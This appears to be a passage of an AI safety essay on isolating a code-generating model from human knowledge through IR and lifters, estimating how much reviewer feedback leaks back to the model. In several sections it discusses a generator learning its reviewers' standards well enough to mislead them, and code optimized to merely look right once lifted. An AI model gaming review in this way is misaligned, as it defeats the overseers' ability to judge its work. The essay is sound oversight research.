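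In the objection most relevant to premise 6, a reader argued that the language barrier fails if the scientist can adapt to feedback and secretly get something out even once. The scientist could learn to translate by collecting pairs of its own text and the matching English. The reader suggested giving it a private alphabet that other software could not interpret without a dictionary, though this would fail if the dictionary leaked.

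For a code generator, such a pair might be the IR of `may_withdraw` beside C containing the name `taken_today`. Developers train neural decompilers on huge numbers of similar pairs, but a capable model might need far fewer. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. Given a few example Python functions in its prompt, it could write some correct Python. It completed a function for decoding a simple cipher by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct answers from models of this kind were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. This is far from learning a language, but it shows that a model can learn a little of an unfamiliar notation from its prompt alone.

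Another reader objected that translation loses detail when people want to follow a model's reasoning. The reader thought developers should just use English if a model does most of its reasoning in writing. A defender of the proposal agreed this was a major drawback and suggested a slightly smarter reporter that could also answer questions about the reasoning. Code reviewers would probably want the same from a lifter. Each time they asked for a better explanation, developers would have a reason to use a lifter with more knowledge of people, and the reviewers would have to rely on it for more.

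### What might go back to the generator

If the generator is cut off from its reviewers, it will keep making mistakes they have already found. Developers will want to improve it, but most ways of doing so give it some information from people.

The simplest way for information about reviewers to reach the generator is to train it on their decisions, rewarding programs they accept and penalising those they reject. Reviewers might also choose the best of several candidates. If their choice only determines which program the bank runs, the generator learns nothing from it, although the bank ends up running the programs that reviewers found most convincing. If the developers train the generator on the winning programs, or keep whichever version of the generator wins most often, information about the reviewers gets into the next generator. Keeping the winning version is the outer-loop optimisation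 that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

Reviewers may also correct the lifted C, and the developers may add the corrected program to the training data. Even if the developers canonicalized it first, the reviewers' changes to its structure would remain. Without canonicalization, the generator would receive human vocabulary directly. If the generator's own IR were stored beside the corrected C, the generator would have the translation pair that the Sumerian proposal's critic warned about.

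Task descriptions reach the generator before it writes anything, so the information they reveal doesn't come from lifting. A request in English might explain that the daily limit protects customers whose cards have been stolen, while a formula for the same rule would reveal much less. Prompts can also include reviewers' comments, which a model can use without further training. The model loses access to those comments when the developers start the next task with a fresh prompt, unless they also keep them as training data.

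### How much information the decisions carry

Information theory gives an upper bound for accept-or-reject decisions. If reviewers accept a program with probability p, their decision carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. When reviewers accept 90% of programs, an acceptance is no surprise and carries only 0.15 bits, while a rejection carries 3.32. The average is

H(0.9) = 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits.

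So 10,000 independent decisions carry at most about 4,700 bits. An even split between acceptance and rejection would raise this to 10,000 bits, and an acceptance rate of 99% would lower it to about 800. Much of this information may not be about people. If a program crashes as soon as it starts, we learn something about the program from its rejection, but almost nothing about the reviewer.

The other ways of sending information back can carry much more. The table uses invented sizes and assumes about one bit per character of English or code, a common rough estimate for English.

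| What goes back for each program | Bits per program | Bits for 10,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, with 90% accepted | At most 0.47 | At most 4,700 |
| The best of 16 candidates | At most 4 | At most 40,000 |
| A correction of 40 characters | About 40 | About 400,000 |
| A comment or task description of 500 characters | About 500 | About 5 million |

On the same estimate, all 10,000 decisions together carry no more information than about 800 words of English.

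*LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient model training by the AI company Thinking Machines, makes a similar comparison. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, provides roughly one bit of information per attempt at a task, while supervised training, which gives the model text to imitate, provides an amount proportional to the text's length. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which Thinking Machines counts as 320,000 bits. Those rewards came from comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. Human reviewers work far more slowly, so they would supply fewer bits.

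Written criticism weakens the model's isolation more than a simple rejection does. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) treats critiques of a model's failures as "high-bandwidth" rewards and reports that training needed less than half as many steps with them. The paper assumes, without measuring, that critiques carry much more information than scores. This is plausible, since a comment such as "customers hate this message" reveals something about people that a rejection does not.

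### Why a small total can still matter

A coding model's training data contains billions of times more information than 4,700 bits, but the 4,700 bits are specifically about what these reviewers accept. If a thousand theories of the reviewers' standards were equally plausible, about ten bits would be enough to pick out the right one.

Some evidence suggests that training can change a model's performance a lot with very little information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with about 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. The model's score rose from 76% to 91%, while supervised training with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The paper also gives an untrained score of 88% for this model, taken from other researchers' tests,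 so the gain may be smaller. The decisions of the bank's reviewers could carry more than twenty times as much information as an update of that size.

Morris and colleagues explain the result by noting that all the useful information in reinforcement learning is in the reward. Features of an answer that lead to a reward keep recurring with it, while irrelevant features average out over many attempts. They also cite research finding that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the model already has. This counts in favour of isolation, because a generator that has never learned about people has fewer abilities related to them for the reward to strengthen. But the generator only has to learn which features of its code tend to precede acceptance, and it can do that without any idea of what a reviewer is.

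John Wentworth gives a theoretical reason for caution in *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?* He asks whether a system that observes a few more bits can gain at most that many bits of control over what happens. His counterexample is a channel that can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password. A sender who guesses the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. A sender who knows it gets the whole million through, so learning 50 bits adds far more than 50 bits of control. The example shows that a small amount of information can have a large effect, but code review doesn't work like a password, and we can't use the example to estimate how much a generator would gain from knowing its reviewers.

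Optimizing for approval through a lifter can reward code that merely looks right once lifted.

### Feedback in a model trained on old text

The closest experiment to a return channel is the training of talkie, a model built on text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues wanted it to converse without picking up modern habits, so they first trained it on examples drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. To make it follow instructions better, they then had a modern language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its answers, and trained it towards the ones the judge preferred. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

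After this stage, a smaller version of talkie spoke in listicles, the list-format articles common on the web. Levine and colleagues conclude that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes the model behave anachronistically. They report the listicles as an observation, without a controlled comparison. The finding also concerns style, and a preference for lists is very different from knowing how to persuade people. Still, it suggests that a judge's preferences can pass into a model through the judge's verdicts alone. An AI reviewer that read lifted code and sent back its preferences could have the same effect on a generator.

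Other modern influences also got in. The filter for the training text missed some later material, so the smaller version knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the current one knows some details of the Second World War. In the final stage of training, Levine and colleagues also used conversations between talkie and another modern model. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Mr. Chatterbox, a similar project, had to use modern models to write practice conversations. Both teams wanted a model without modern influence but used modern models to make it useful, and developers of an isolated generator would be tempted to do the same.

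Levine and colleagues hope to use their models of old text as judges. For code, the equivalent would be an automatic check against a specification. The program and the specification fully determine the result of the check, so training on it can't reveal anything about the reviewers that the specification doesn't. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly suggest that some safety methods based on human feedback might also work with purely algorithmic feedback.

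### Whether isolation was ever complete

Worrying about 4,700 bits may seem excessive, since the generator's problems and tests reveal things about people anyway. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that abstract tasks do too, and a reader in a later discussion of STEM AI thought that the range and format of its problems would reveal human technology and psychology.

Tests for `may_withdraw` would do this on a small scale. Limits such as 500 suggest that people like round numbers. A test in which the customer exceeds the limit by exactly one pound shows where programmers expect mistakes.

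The objection is right that complete isolation isn't available, so lifting cannot destroy it. But isolation was supposed to reduce particular dangers, and those depend on which facts about people the generator learns, not just on how many bits of information it gets. Learning the leap-year rule from its training programs hardly helps a generator mislead a reviewer, but training on thousands of that reviewer's decisions may.

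Developers can also control the influence of reviewers' decisions more easily than that of the training data. They can choose not to train on the decisions, or keep a copy of the generator from before they did. Human affairs are spread throughout the training programs, and nobody knows how to remove them all. One reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay worried that trying hard to reduce human modelling might leave the rest in implicit forms that are harder to understand, which would also make it harder to tell whether the effort had worked.

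Premise 6 is therefore wrong about what weakens the model's isolation. Training on reviewers' decisions weakens it whether they read lifted code or ordinary source. Lifting contributes by making the code clear enough that their decisions depend on what it does and how it reads. If reviewers couldn't understand the code at all, their decisions would reveal little about their standards, but the review would also be worthless.

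### Five designs compared

The table assumes that no human feedback goes back to the generator.

| Design | What the generator learns about people | What reviewers can judge | What developers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable source throughout | A lot: vocabulary, explanations, habits and human affairs | Most: both intrinsic defects and defects against intent | The compiler, and that names and comments are not misleading |
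| Names and comments removed, high-level syntax kept | Less: some habits, plus human affairs in strings and rules | Intrinsic defects; defects against intent only with a specification | The compiler, and whoever wrote the specification |
| IR with a deterministic lifter | Slightly less again, mainly because some authorship style disappears | About the same as with high-level syntax, if the lifter recovers the structure | The lifter's rules, or an equivalence check on each translation |
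| IR with a learned lifter | The same as with a deterministic lifter | Seemingly as much as with readable source, but the names are guesses | The lifter, including names that no equivalence check can verify |
| IR with specification checking | The same, plus whatever the specification reveals | Whether the specification is right, but little that it leaves out | The checker, its model of how the code runs, and the specification |

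Removing names while keeping high-level syntax looks better than using IR with a deterministic lifter. IR hides little more from the generator, and developers then need a lifter to recover loops and expressions they could have kept.

A learned lifter makes the code look most like ordinary source without changing what the generator has learned. But it adds a model trained on people's code to the system, and reviewers need a specification to check its guessed names against.

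Specification checking doesn't require IR, so developers could combine it with high-level syntax without names. Reviewers could then read the program's structure and rely on the checker to check rules such as the daily limit. The generator could also train on the checker's results without learning anything more about its reviewers. Where nobody can write a specification, people would still have to judge the result, and the developers would have to choose whether to use those judgements to improve the generator or keep it isolated from them.
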